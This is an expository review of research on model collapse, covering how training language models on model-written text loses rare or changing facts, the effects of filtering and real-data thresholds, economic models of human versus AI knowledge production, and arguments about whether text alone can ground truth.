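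Their evidence from language models is less conclusive. They mixed children's stories written by GPT-2, a small model from 2019, with the stories it had learned from. A larger share of synthetic stories slowed improvement. They expected performance to level off eventually but did not observe this, although it did level off in a test with images of handwritten digits.

For errors about the world, the useful part of this theory is the distinction between noise and consistent mistakes. If model-written pages give many different wrong years for the bridge, each wrong year is rare, and the right year can still stand out in a large corpus. If they all repeat 1931, collecting ten times as much of the same mixture leaves that error's share unchanged.

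### Eight meanings of collapse

Gerstgrasser and colleagues say that accumulating data avoids collapse, and Dohmatob and colleagues say that mixing in real data generally does not. The two results are compatible because collapse in the first paper means that error grows without limit from one generation to the next, while in the second it means that error stops falling as the training set grows.

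In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) found eight definitions of model collapse in 28 papers. Three concern average error on real data: a catastrophic rise, any rise at all, or a rise without limit. Another, used in *A Tale of Tails* (2024), is a change in the scaling law, the relation between the amount of data and a model's performance. The remaining four describe changes in what a model produces: the variance of its outputs falls towards zero, whole groups of outputs vanish or merge, rare outputs vanish, or outputs appear that the real data would not support.

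A single paper can shift between definitions of collapse. Shumailov and colleagues define it as the loss of rare data and of resemblance to the original data. They also prove that in a series of bell curves, each fitted to samples from the one before, the curves move ever further from the first. Schaeffer and colleagues show that this happens because the average drifts, which is a separate failure from the loss of rare values.

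None of the eight definitions mentions truth, though two cover some factual errors. The disappearance of rare data covers the loss of an uncommon fact, such as the bridge's correct opening year. The appearance of unsupported data covers some invented facts, and Schaeffer and colleagues note that search companies could be badly harmed by training on hallucinated facts. But both definitions compare a model with its original data, not with the world. A model that repeats the guidebook's 1931 has not collapsed under either definition, nor has one that repeats an outdated answer from the original text.

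Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that average error is unlikely to explode, because developers add new data to old and improve their filters. They do expect some rare data to disappear, but can't say how much or how quickly. Two of the paper's four authors, Rylan Schaeffer and Sanmi Koyejo, also worked on *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, so they are defending a position they already held. Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that, in a simple model of sampling loss, developers could train trillions of models before noticing the onset of total collapse. That is reassuring about language as a whole, but in the same kind of model, a single statement that occurs once has a 37% chance of disappearing in the first generation.

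### How much real data is enough

*Physical Review Letters* published *Lost in Retraining* (Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi, 2025) in May 2026. Caswell's story about the paper for Tom's Guide, *The internet is full of AI slop* (June 2026), reported that even tiny amounts of human data may prevent collapse. Live Science's story about it, *How can we prevent AI models from cannibalizing themselves*, described the remedy as a single human-made data point.

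The paper studies exponential families, a class of fairly simple statistical models that includes the bell curve. In each round, a program draws samples from the current model, adds samples from an outside source, and fits the model again. With standard fitting and no outside samples, the model always collapses over successive rounds. In several of the paper's examples, one outside sample per round prevents this, even if the number of model-made samples grows without limit.

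The outside sample has to arrive in every round, though, and preventing collapse does not make the model accurate. In the long run, the probability of finding the lineage at a given setting $\theta$ is proportional to

$$e^{-2m\,D_{\text{KL}}(q|\theta)}$$

where $q$ is the outside source and $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the model is from it. Suppose the lineage is estimating the average number of calls a helpline receives in an hour, and the true average is 10. If the counts follow a Poisson distribution, the usual model for such events, one outside count per round leaves the estimate wandering around 10 with a standard deviation of about 2.2. A hundred outside counts per round reduce this to about 0.22. Extra model-made counts don't help.

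The estimate also settles around the outside source, even if that source is wrong. In another of the paper's examples, a mathematical preference for moderate settings prevents collapse without any outside data. So a lineage can avoid collapse in this sense without receiving any information about the world. Jangjoo and colleagues acknowledge that large neural networks work in a very different regime from the models they analysed.

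Other recent theory gives no single minimum for the amount of real data needed. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (2026) proves that, for estimating a bell curve, any fixed share of real data above zero is enough to avoid collapse, and so is a share that shrinks slowly. But the estimate of the average converges more slowly as the real share approaches zero. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) uses a different mathematical approach and concludes that the effective amount of human data needed is greater than earlier work implied. Seddik and colleagues prove that a lineage stays close to its first generation if the amount of synthetic data is exponentially smaller than the amount of real data. A lineage that doesn't meet this condition may still be stable. In their test with a small language model trained on Shakespeare, mixing in real text kept the lineage stable.

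Experiments with particular ratios of real to synthetic data are hard to compare. *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026) studies diffusion models, the type behind many image generators, and finds that they remain stable when 90% of each training round's data are fresh samples from the real distribution. *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) notes that in some earlier studies a small share of synthetic data does significant damage, while in others real data reduce or prevent the damage.

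*Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training* (Du, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the most specific thresholds for language models. The researchers further trained models of 410 million to 12 billion parameters on data that was 0% to 50% synthetic. Performance stayed within 3% of the baseline when up to 20% of the data was synthetic, and fell by 8% to 15% when more than 30% was. These figures deserve caution. The paper says that the models' confidence became unreliable two to three generations before accuracy fell, but the researchers ran at most three generations. It also describes Shumailov and colleagues' work as a study of image generators, although the main experiment in that work used a language model.

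*Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (2026) forecasts the probability that a model's coverage of a rare category will drop below a set fraction of its original level within a given number of generations. This approach is better suited to facts than tracking average quality. A developer could use the forecast to decide how much real data each rare subject needs.

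None of these thresholds is directly comparable to the share of human-written pages on the web, because "real data" in the theory means samples from the true distribution. A corpus could be 90% human-written and still contain no fresh data about the bridge.

### What perplexity and variety miss

Perplexity is an average over every token, and very few tokens carry a particular fact. In an article of 1,000 tokens, one token might be the year the bridge opened. If a model's probability for the correct year falls from 0.9 to 0.1, the loss on that token rises by 2.2, but the average loss rises by only 0.0022. A perplexity of 20 would become 20.04. A researcher would hardly notice the change, even though the model now usually gets the year wrong. If the test article repeated the guidebook's mistake, perplexity would improve as the model learned the wrong year.

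Measures of variety can also miss lost facts. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) lists the usual warning signs of collapse: frequent tokens become more probable, the text contains fewer distinct word sequences, and performance on rare names and subjects gets worse. Only the last can reveal a lost fact directly. Replacing 1932 with 1931 throughout a corpus barely changes its variety, and a model that gives a different false birthday each time somebody asks will produce more varied text than one that always gives the correct date.

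Shumailov and colleagues' samples include such errors. The model with the best perplexity in their experiment, trained on real Wikipedia text, continued the passage about church towers by describing an "18th-century" church "which dates from the late 19th century". The next generation mentioned a St Peter's Basilica in Buenos Aires. Both passages are much more readable than the list of jackrabbits, and a reader who didn't know the buildings might well believe them. Finding such errors requires asking each generation factual questions and checking its answers against a source other than the training text.

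## False and outdated facts across generations of models

A few researchers have begun to ask every generation of a model lineage the same factual questions. Some of the errors they find occur because a fact was lost in copying from one model to the next. Others occur because each model accurately copied a fact that was no longer true. The number of errors that build up depends on how much fresh data the lineage receives, and people may supply less of it once they can ask a model instead of finding things out for themselves.

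### Fluent answers with wrong facts

In *Knowledge Collapse in LLMs*, Keisha, Wu and colleagues (2025) started with Gemma 3 1B, a post-trained model with one billion parameters, and trained it further on 64-token passages based on Wikipedia. The previous generation of the model had written a quarter, half or all of the passages. They then tested every generation on 100 questions in each of five subjects, including geography and world religions, from MMLU, a standard multiple-choice exam.

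In one study, models trained over successive generations on text that included model output declined in three stages. At first they stayed accurate. Then accuracy fell while the answers remained fluent, confident and in the right format, a stage called knowledge collapse. In the last stage the text itself broke down. On a question about Spanish aims in the Americas, the model trained with 25% model-written text still chose the correct answer, territorial expansion, at generation 4. By generation 6 it answered that the Spanish were escaping oppression at home, with a probability of 0.94. With 50% model-written text it had switched to that answer by generation 4, and with 100% it was soon producing fragments of sentences.

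The experiment can't show how much of the decline comes from model-written text, because no lineage trained on human text alone. Part of the decline could come from repeatedly training an assistant on passages that have little to do with the exam. One result suggests this: accuracy on the religion questions fell by 0.84 percentage points per generation with general passages, but by 0.05 with only passages about religion. The published sample answers also contain an anomaly, since the 100% lineage gets the Spanish question wrong at generation 0, when all three lineages should still be the same unmodified model.

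Myakala and colleagues cite this study to argue that nobody will detect a contaminated model by inspecting its output, but their own small test used only one generation of synthetic text and found no loss of accuracy.

In *Recursive LLM Degradation in Biomedical Question Answering*, Bhandari and Lingthep (2026) trained two Qwen2.5 models on answers to 5,000 biomedical questions over four generations. Each generation learned from the previous generation's answers or, in the control, from the original human answers. When the larger model, with 3 billion parameters, learned from model answers, the match between the diseases named in its answers and those in expert answers fell by 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the control it rose by 0.01. Answers also grew from 42 words to 60, while the control's shrank slightly. They did not become more repetitive, but the software prevented the model from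 repeating any sequence of three tokens.

This is better evidence that model-written answers cause the damage, though the scores are only a rough guide to accuracy. A correct synonym counted as a miss, nobody checked whether the answers were medically right, and the researchers ran each condition only twice.

### Lost facts and stale facts

In both experiments the right answers stayed the same throughout. Le (2026), in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, considers a world in which they change. Let $q_t$ be the share of facts that generation $t$ has right. Then

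$$q_{t+1} = \phi + (1-\phi)\,\sigma\,(1-u)\,q_t$$

Here $\phi$ is the probability that the fresh part of the next corpus supplies a given fact. If it doesn't, the next model can learn the fact only from its predecessor's text. For that to work, the predecessor must have had the fact right, the copy must preserve it (probability $\sigma$), and the fact must not have changed in the meantime (probability $1-u$). After many generations the share settles at

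$$q^* = \frac{\phi}{1-(1-\phi)\,\sigma\,(1-u)}$$

With $\phi$ = 0.2 and $\sigma$ = 0.8, the lineage ends up with 56% of facts right in a world that never changes. If one fact in ten changes per generation, the share falls to 47%.

A second equation in the paper gives the share of stale answers, which in that example is about 8%. For the remaining 45% of facts, the model has neither the current value nor an old one. If copying were perfect ($\sigma$ = 1), the model would have 71% right and the other 29% would be stale. Perfect copying would therefore make the model more accurate but also more than triple its stale answers.

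$\phi$ differs from fact to fact. A small amount of fresh text will mention a famous person, but it may take a great deal to mention an obscure one. $\phi$ also isn't the same as the fresh share of the corpus. When Le trained simple word-prediction models on Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*, a corpus that was 10% fresh got 15% of its usual stock of rarer words from the fresh part, and one that was 50% fresh got 60%.

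### Two thousand fictional people

Le tested the chain on OPT-125m, the small model that Shumailov and colleagues had used. The facts were the home cities of 2,000 fictional people, spread over 50 cities. The training text used 16 sentence patterns, such as "X is home to Y", to state where people lived. Each corpus mentioned the 200 best-known people hundreds of times and the 1,000 least-known about once each. Between generations, each person moved to another city with probability $u$.

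Fresh text made up 10%, 30% or 50% of each corpus, and the previous model wrote the rest. In half of these lineages, every generation started training from OPT-125m's original pretrained parameters, and in the other half from its predecessor's parameters. Five rates of change, three runs of each combination and some lineages trained only on fresh text brought the total to 105 lineages. The table gives the share of people whose current city the model named, averaged over generations 6 to 10, with the share of stale answers in brackets.

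| Fresh share | Starting point | No changes | 10% change per generation | 40% change per generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Restart | 11% (0%) | 8% (4%) | 4% (10%) |
| 10% | Inherit | 36% (0%) | 24% (9%) | 9% (20%) |
| 30% | Restart | 19% (0%) | 18% (3%) | 12% (8%) |
| 30% | Inherit | 65% (0%) | 50% (8%) | 28% (21%) |
| 50% | Restart | 32% (0%) | 29% (2%) | 23% (7%) |
| 50% | Inherit | 81% (0%) | 68% (7%) | 46% (19%) |

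Lineages trained only on fresh text stayed between 52% and 55% at every rate of change.

Inheriting parameters helps most when nothing changes, because each generation adds what it learns from new text to what it inherited. With 30% fresh text, the inheriting lineages are 46 percentage points ahead of the restarted ones in a static world, but only 16 ahead when 40% of people move each generation. They also give more than twice as many stale answers. Even so, they are more accurate in every row, and restarting just to avoid stale facts would usually remove more correct answers than stale ones. The exception is 10% fresh text with 40% change, where restarting lowers the share of correct answers by 5 points and the share of stale ones by 10.

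Some stale answers are wrong guesses that happen to match an old address. At the highest rate of change, a person has had about three earlier addresses by the later generations, so a wrong guess among the other 49 cities names one of them about 6% of the time. With 30% fresh text, chance alone would produce between 5 and 6 of the 8 points of stale answers in the restarted lineages, but fewer than 5 of the 21 in the inheriting lineages. The evidence that old facts persist is therefore much stronger where models inherit parameters.

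Le estimated $\phi$ and $\sigma$ from the restarted lineages in the static world, then used the chain to predict accuracy and the share of stale answers at each rate of change, without further fitting. For people mentioned a few times per corpus, the predictions were off by an average of 2.3 percentage points for accuracy and 1.5 for the share of stale answers. The method failed for the best-known people. Their facts hardly declined in the static world, so Le could not distinguish the effects of $\phi$ and $\sigma$, and some predictions were off by as much as 70 points. The chain also fits the inheriting lineages poorly because it has no term for facts stored in parameters.

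New topics do much less harm than changed facts. Le trained further lineages on abstracts of language-technology papers from 2023 to 2026, all more recent than OPT-125m's pretraining data. Replacing the abstracts with newer ones at every generation hardly affected the results, because a paper on a new topic rarely makes an old abstract false. In this test, inheriting parameters worked less well than restarting, and the models got steadily worse at predicting rare words. *SIGMA* (2026) likewise reports only a mild loss of variety over 50 generations when every generation restarts from the same base model.

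These experiments are much simpler than training a commercial chatbot. OPT-125m is tiny, and each person in Le's world has one attribute that changes independently. In real life, related facts change together. When a representative retires, the list of candidates, the likely winner and next year's office-holder all change, and a capable model might infer one change from another. Real text also often includes a date, which could help a model prefer the newer claim.

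The fact lineages also discarded each old corpus, so they do not test the remedy of Gerstgrasser and colleagues, who kept all earlier text. When facts change, that remedy can favor outdated ones. If ten corpora contain a person's old address and one contains the new address, a model that matches the frequencies in its training text will usually give the old one.

### Why filters for likely text remove rare facts

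Developers commonly use a language model to score candidate training text and discard text with a low probability. This removes a lot of gibberish, but it also removes unusual statements, because a passage with a rare name or an unexpected date has a lower probability than the same passage with a common one. The next model is then trained on fewer rare statements and gives them even lower probability, so a filter that uses it discards more of them.

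Le measured the loss of rarer words and variety using OPT-125m and Wikipedia text. At each generation, the model wrote 8,000 passages, and the software kept the 4,000 to which the model assigned the highest probability. After ten generations, the training corpus's coverage of rarer words was 5% of its starting level, compared with 57% when the software kept a random half instead. Keeping the most probable half also reduced variety, to 267 different three-word sequences per 1,000 words, compared with 940 for the random half.

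Suppose a model writes ten sentences about the bridge that differ only in the opening year, nine with 1931 and one with the correct year, 1932. A filter that keeps the more likely half will keep five copies of 1931 and delete the only correct sentence.

Reversing the filter to favour rare words doesn't solve the problem. When Le did this in the word-prediction models, the corpus kept 56% of those words instead of 20%, but the models became worse at predicting human text because many of the rare sequences in the output were mistakes. Filters that select synthetic text for its similarity to human text may do less harm in other settings. Le cites work in which they had little effect when developers mixed the synthetic text with human text. Le's own lineages had no human text to offset the filter, which Le applied at every generation.

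A filter can test whether a passage is useful. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, trained two 7-billion-parameter models for ten generations. A larger model scored each passage on whether a reader could extract answers from it, whether it contradicted itself and whether a summary kept its meaning. Keeping the top 70% preserved the systematic link between sentence structure and meaning, while keeping a random 70% did not. This is encouraging for the quality of the language, but a clear and consistent passage that wrongly gives 1931 as a bridge's opening year would pass all three tests, and a filter would need information about the bridge to remove it.

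### Rogers' paradox and the price of finding out

Someone has to find that information, and Le also asks why anyone would bother if a model will answer for free. In 1988, Alan Rogers modeled a similar problem, in which people must keep up with a changing environment. They can learn for themselves what works, or copy someone else with less effort. Copying does well while most people learn for themselves, so more people take it up. But then fewer people notice when the environment changes, and what people copy goes out of date. Copying spreads until copiers do no better than learners, and the population ends up no better off than if nobody could copy, a result known as Rogers' paradox.

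*Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction* (Collins, Bhatt and Sucholutsky, 2025) simulates people who can consult an AI system that learns from the whole population at once. Average fitness was 0.58 when people could only learn for themselves, and still 0.58 when they could also consult the AI without penalty.

Le extends the idea to models trained on what people write. A right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0. People who find out a fact for themselves are always right but pay a cost $c$, so they end up with $1-c$. People who ask the model pay nothing and get $a$ on average, where $a$ is the model's accuracy. If $a$ is above $1-c$, more people ask. They then write down what the model told them, the next corpus contains less fresh data, and the next model is less accurate. If $a$ drops below $1-c$, some people go back to finding out. The switching stops when

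$$a^* = 1-c$$

If finding out a fact lowers the payoff by 0.3, the model's accuracy settles at 70%, regardless of its size or how much text it trains on. The average payoff is also 0.7, the same as before the model existed.

With perfect copying, the share of fresh data that keeps the model at this level is

$$f^* = \frac{u\,(1-c)}{c\,(1-u)}$$

If 5% of facts change between models and $c$ is 0.3, the fresh share is 12%. If finding out is easier, with $c$ at only 0.1, more people find out for themselves, and the fresh share rises to 47% and the model's accuracy to 90%. So anything that makes facts easier to establish, such as open records or a well-run election website, should also improve the models in the long run.

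When the model publishes text directly, more people must find things out for themselves to keep the share of fresh data at 12%. The proportion who must do so rises from 12% with no such text to 31% when the model writes 60% of the corpus.

The strict paradox depends on everyone having the same cost of learning. When Le spread the costs evenly between 0 and 0.6 and let the model write 30% of the corpus, the model's accuracy settled at 81% and the average payoff rose from 0.70 to 0.84. People with the highest costs gained most, and nobody lost. If the model instead always gives the majority answer in its corpus, it repeats an old fact until new reports outnumber the old ones, and the share of fresh data required rises from 12% to 32%.

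Checking improves the outcome much more. Suppose people ask the model, test the answer against the world at a cost $c_v$, and find out for themselves only if it fails. What they write is then correct, so it also improves the next model. Le proves that checking pays if $c_v$ is less than $c(1-c)$, which is 0.21 in the main example. Provided that the corpus does not contain too much model-written text, accuracy then settles at

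$$a^{**} = 1-\frac{c_v}{1-c}$$

When the effort of checking is 0.05, this figure is 93%, and at 0.2 it is 71%, hardly better than with no checking. A link to a source helps in this way only if reading the source takes much less effort than answering the question from scratch.

Le derived these results mathematically and confirmed them by simulating the same assumptions, but did not test them with trained models or real users. Le assumes that people stop asking the language model as soon as asking is no longer worthwhile. This is especially doubtful because they would have to notice how often the model is wrong. If its errors are as fluent as those in Keisha and colleagues' experiment, many people will overrate it, so too many would rely on it and its accuracy could fall below $1-c$.

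### Economic models of AI and human learning

Le attributes the trouble to model errors, but Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) reach a bleaker conclusion in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* even though they assume that the AI's advice is good. In their model, a sound decision requires general knowledge, such as how bonds work, and knowledge of one's own circumstances. People acquire both through the same effort, and some of the general knowledge spreads to everyone else. When an AI system gives people advice that fits their circumstances, they put in less effort and add less to the general knowledge that others share.

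If AI advice is accurate enough and people cut their own effort sharply enough, general knowledge eventually shrinks to nothing. Cutting effort is sensible for each person because most of the benefit of adding to general knowledge goes to others. Better ways of pooling human knowledge always help in this model, but more accurate AI advice can leave people worse off in the long run. The paper therefore considers a policy of deliberately making the advice less precise. Some general knowledge survives if synthetic data can partly replace human effort.

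In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins objects that every cohort in the model is identical and that generations never overlap. In real communities, older people pass on what they know, and Robbins argues that including them would change the model's central result about stability.

*Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse* (Baumann, Akçay and Plotkin, 2026) treats AI use as free-riding. Pairs of people share the benefit of a joint product, and each person can do the work, leave it to AI or do nothing. AI work costs less than human work, but its quality falls as more people use it, because later models train on the results. In one of the paper's examples, human work costs 2, AI work costs 1.5, and half the population ends up using AI. Average welfare is 2.25, compared with 2.5 without AI. The paper proves that AI always lowers welfare when people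 would have done a task without it and end up divided between human and AI work. For tasks that nobody would otherwise do, AI raises welfare or leaves it unchanged.

The fall in quality is an assumption in this paper, not a finding. Quality may not fall as use grows if developers keep old data and continue to improve their models, and in that case the paper's equations give no loss of welfare. The pace of retraining may matter too. In *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove that an AI system that pools people's beliefs cannot reliably improve their learning if it updates too quickly. They also find that systems trained on local or topic-specific data improve learning in all the environments studied.

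### Are people writing less in public?

The clearest evidence comes from Stack Overflow, a public site where programmers ask and answer questions. In July 2026 users posted 1,442 questions there, about 99% fewer than at the peak in 2014, according to PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July*.

Chatbots did not cause all of the decline in Stack Overflow questions. Questions had begun to fall faster in June 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT's release, as The Pragmatic Engineer's *Stack overflow is almost dead* points out. Techzine reports that many users also blame hostile moderators. The best estimate of ChatGPT's effect covers only its first six months, so it can't simply be extended to the whole 99% decline. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) describes the 2024 study behind it, by del Rio-Chanona and others, which found that questions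 fell by about a quarter relative to similar platforms and to regions with restricted access to ChatGPT. The comparison rules out causes that affected all these places equally.

The loss of knowledge is probably smaller than the loss of questions. The valuable new information is usually in the answers, where someone reports what worked, and PPC Land's figure does not count answers. Many of the missing questions may also have been repeats. *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (2026) examined questions from 2020 to 2025 and found that the fall in easy ones was almost entirely in topics that the site already covered well. Difficult questions rose in both well-covered and thinly covered topics, presumably as a share of the total, given how far the total fell. *Programming Language Co-Usage Patterns on Stack Overflow* (2026) similarly cites research finding that the remaining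 questions are longer and harder.

Some of the knowledge may have moved instead of disappearing. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* notes that the same reasoning could now be happening in private chats and company wikis. If so, an AI company may be able to learn from its users' conversations, while its competitors and the public cannot.

The evidence about Wikipedia is thinner. Acemoglu and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Lyu and others, which found that people read and wrote articles less in areas where ChatGPT is a good substitute.

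Researchers have measured a fall in the number of questions people post publicly, and have linked part of the fall over a short period to ChatGPT. They have not measured how much effort it takes to find facts out, what share of people still do so, or any resulting drop in the accuracy of commercial models. So far accuracy has risen. The best score on Artificial Analysis' factual benchmark rose steeply in the year to November 2026, while posting on Stack Overflow declined.

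Programming may also be a misleading guide to other subjects because its answers are often easier to check. A programmer can often check a chatbot's answer in seconds by running the code, and in Le's model, easy checking keeps later language models accurate. A voter who wants to check which congressional district an address is in has to find the right official map, and a historian who doubts the opening year of a bridge may need to visit an archive.

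## Why text alone may not settle what is true

A historian who can't visit the archives may have only ten written mentions of a bridge, nine dating it to 1931 and one to 1932. The tenth writer may have made a typing error, or the other nine may all have copied a faulty guidebook. If the mentions would look the same either way, reading them more carefully won't show which happened. A language model trained on them has the same problem, whatever its size.

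### Two worlds with the same corpus

Suppose two possible worlds would produce exactly the same corpus. In world A, the bridge opened in 1931 and one writer mistyped the year. In world B, it opened in 1932 and nine writers copied the guidebook. A training method receives only the corpus, so it produces the same model in both worlds. (If it uses random numbers, it produces each possible model with the same probability in both.) The model therefore answers "1931" equally often in A and B, and since each answer is right in at most one of them,

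$$P_A(\text{right}) + P_B(\text{right}) \le 1$$

Suppose the correct answer is 1931 in world A and 1932 in world B. A model that answers 1931 nine times in ten and 1932 otherwise is right 90% of the time in world A and 10% in world B. One that always answers 1931 is right 100% of the time in world A and 0% in world B. A larger model or a better training objective can change how accuracy is divided between the two worlds, but can't raise the sum above 100%.

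The worlds must match on every page of the corpus, not only on the ten mentions. Suppose world B also had a 5% chance of producing an engineer's diary with the true date, and world A had none. The total could then reach 1.05, because a model could answer 1932 whenever the diary turned up. In general, the total can be at most $1 + d$, where $d$ is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the two worlds in the probability of any set of corpora.

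The argument applies only if the corpus is the model's sole source of facts about the bridge. A developer who knows the date and deletes the guidebook's copies adds outside information, and so does a rater who gives the answer 1931 a low score. A user's question can also contain evidence, so it must be the same in both worlds. The worlds need not be equally likely. If most guidebooks are right, a model that follows them will usually be right about bridges, but it will still be wrong about this one in world B.

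In *Why LLMs Hallucinate, And How To Get (Evidential) Closure*, Bouyamourn (2023) formally describes truth as an "unidentified nuisance parameter", meaning that its value can change without changing the model's output. The paper also proves that a corpus of only true statements does not guarantee true answers, because a model can combine those statements into a new sentence that none of them supports.

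These theorems rule out a guarantee, but they don't show how often text misleads a model. Bouyamourn's proof keeps the corpus fixed while changing which sentences are true. That assumption is reasonable for the bridge, but much less so for the paper's own example, the 2020 US presidential election. If Donald Trump had won, newspapers, courts and government websites would have published very different text. The limit matters most for questions where a different answer would have left the text almost unchanged.

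### Meaning and truth

Philosophers encountered a related problem when asking how words get their meaning. Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, imagines someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, where every definition leads only to more unknown symbols. Codebreakers manage something similar, but they already have a first language and experience of the world. Harnad doubts that anyone could learn a first language this way. He proposes connecting basic words to the senses, for example through the ability to tell a horse from a donkey by sight, and defining other words from those.

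Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, apply the problem to language models. Two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable, learns to predict the replies, and then cuts in and impersonates one of the speakers. It can manage small talk, and can respond plausibly to a description of a coconut catapult ("Cool idea, great job!"). But when the other speaker asks how to fend off a bear with some sticks, the octopus can't help, because it has never connected the words "bear" and "stick" to actual bears and sticks. GPT-2 replied "You're not going to get away with this!" when Bender and Koller gave it the bear question.

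Current chatbots give far better advice, but this doesn't show that text alone is enough, because developers train them on more than ordinary text. Goldberg (2023), in *Some remarks on Large Language Models*, points to three additions in ChatGPT: written instructions paired with examples of the task, computer code paired with descriptions in plain language, and human feedback. Training on enough examples in which "summarize" precedes a summary links the word to an activity. Harnad (2024), in *Language Writ Large*, still holds that ChatGPT lacks a direct sensory connection to the world, but he is surprised by how well it does and suggests that regularities in very large amounts of language may help. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the field "remains deeply divided" over whether models understand what they read and write.

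Correcting a model's errors about the world doesn't require settling that dispute. Bender and Koller warn against confusing what a speaker means with what is true, since speakers can be mistaken or lie. If both islanders had read the faulty guidebook, an octopus that understood every word they said would still get the bridge's opening year wrong.

Work by William Merrill and various coauthors makes the gap between meaning and truth more precise. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022), in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, prove that a perfect model of text contains information about which sentences entail which others. In their simplest case, writers choose at random among the sentences they believe. Sentence $x$ then entails sentence $y$ exactly when

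$$p(xy) = p(xx)$$

If $x$ entails $y$, a writer who has just written $x$ is as likely to add $y$ as to repeat $x$. For example, anyone who believes that John has at least two cats also believes that he has at least one, so a writer who has stated the first can always add the second without saying something they don't believe. The proof assumes that writers believe what they write, but those beliefs can be false. A model could therefore learn that opening in 1931 rules out opening in 1932 just as well if every writer had the wrong year.

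This result depends on assumptions about how people write. A more realistic version assumes that writers avoid stating what they have already implied, which should make entailed sentences rare. *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?* (Merrill, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested that version on models from GPT-2 to Llama-2. The models' probabilities separated entailed sentences from others better than chance, but mostly in the opposite direction from the one predicted, with entailed sentences more likely than others. Real writers repeat and explain themselves. In six collections of text, between 0.24% and 1.9% of the sentences tested followed from the five before them, far more than the theory allows. So even a plausible assumption about writers can lead to the wrong conclusion about what their text reveals.

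An earlier paper, *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues, 2021), considers a learner with more help. The learner can ask whether two expressions have the same value in a given context, and it always receives a true answer. If every expression keeps its value in all contexts, the learner can reproduce the language's equality relations. If values depend on context, it may fail, which the paper proves with a two-worlds argument. Suppose a language contains a hidden number, and the learner has confirmed that every value it tried, up to 1,000, is below that number. The hidden number could be 1,001 or infinite. Both possibilities fit every answer so far, but 2,000 is below the hidden number only if that number is infinite.

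This standard is strict because the learner must make no mistakes on any value, however large. If nobody will ever ask about values above a million, about 20 well-chosen questions are enough. The researchers don't claim to have proved anything about English.

### How the world gets into text

The main reply to all these arguments is that the world causes much of the text. Server logs, laboratory reports and company accounts record events, and different events would have produced different records. Even critics of language models accept part of this. In *Three ideas from linguistics that everyone in AI should know*, Marcus and Murphy (2022) argue that the models lack any connection between words and things, but grant that the models' predictions are often good because the world has structure and what people say correlates with it.

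Language models may also be able to connect words to things more easily than Marcus and Murphy suppose. In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) describe a student, Luke, who has read only one sentence about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, which says that he proved arithmetic incomplete. Kurt Gödel proved that, so Luke says something false when he repeats the claim. But he still refers to Peano, because he belongs to a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano. If ants happened to trace the same sentence in the sand, they would have said nothing about anyone. Mandelkern and Linzen think a model trained on Luke's sentence may well be closer to Luke than to the ants, though they don't claim to have settled the matter.

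*Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) likewise argues that a model's words can refer to things through a causal chain leading back to the original texts, even if no person supervises the process. On this view, a model late in a lineage would still be writing about the same bridge as the first guidebook. But referring to the right bridge doesn't ensure that the model gives the right date. Luke, for example, refers to Peano even though the only substantial thing he has learned about him is false.

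Mandelkern and Linzen also retell Hilary Putnam's story of Twin Earth, a planet just like Earth except that the liquid people call "water" there has a different chemical composition. Before modern chemistry, writers on the two planets could have produced identical books about water. A model trained on those books could not give the right chemical formula on both planets, but chemists could by testing the liquid.

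For many facts, text does much better. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, tested whether Llama-2, a family of models from Meta, had learned where places are. They ran the names of nearly 40,000 places through the models and recorded the internal numbers each name produced. They then fitted a probe, a simple formula that estimates latitude and longitude from those numbers, and tried it on places they had left out. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average location, the largest model scored 0.91. It scored 0.84 for the years in which historical figures died. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) applied a newer kind of probe to the smallest Llama-2 model, using two of the same datasets, and also found representations of space and time.

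However, Gurnee and Tegmark supplied the true coordinates used to fit the probe. When they left a whole country out of the fitting data, the probe tended to place it in the right direction but the wrong position. On average, the probe then put 16% of other places closer to a place's true location than it put the place itself, compared with 7% when no whole country was left out and 50% by chance. They take this as weak evidence that the model had learned the geography itself, while the probe had to learn to convert it into human coordinates.

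Geography is a favourable case because many other statements depend on it. If Denver were in Canada, timetables, weather reports, tax guides and election results would all be different. Changing the year a bridge opened might affect only a few pages. Gurnee and Tegmark's world dataset also included only places whose Wikipedia articles had at least 5,000 views over three years. The same model scored just 0.36 for places within New York City, many of them obscure.

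### Does predicting text require a model of the world?

A bolder reply is that, with enough text and capacity, pretraining must lead to a model of the world. The training objective is to predict text, and to do that perfectly, a model would have to capture whatever produced the text, including the writers and the events they describe. For example, it could not predict a weather station's readings without in effect forecasting the weather.

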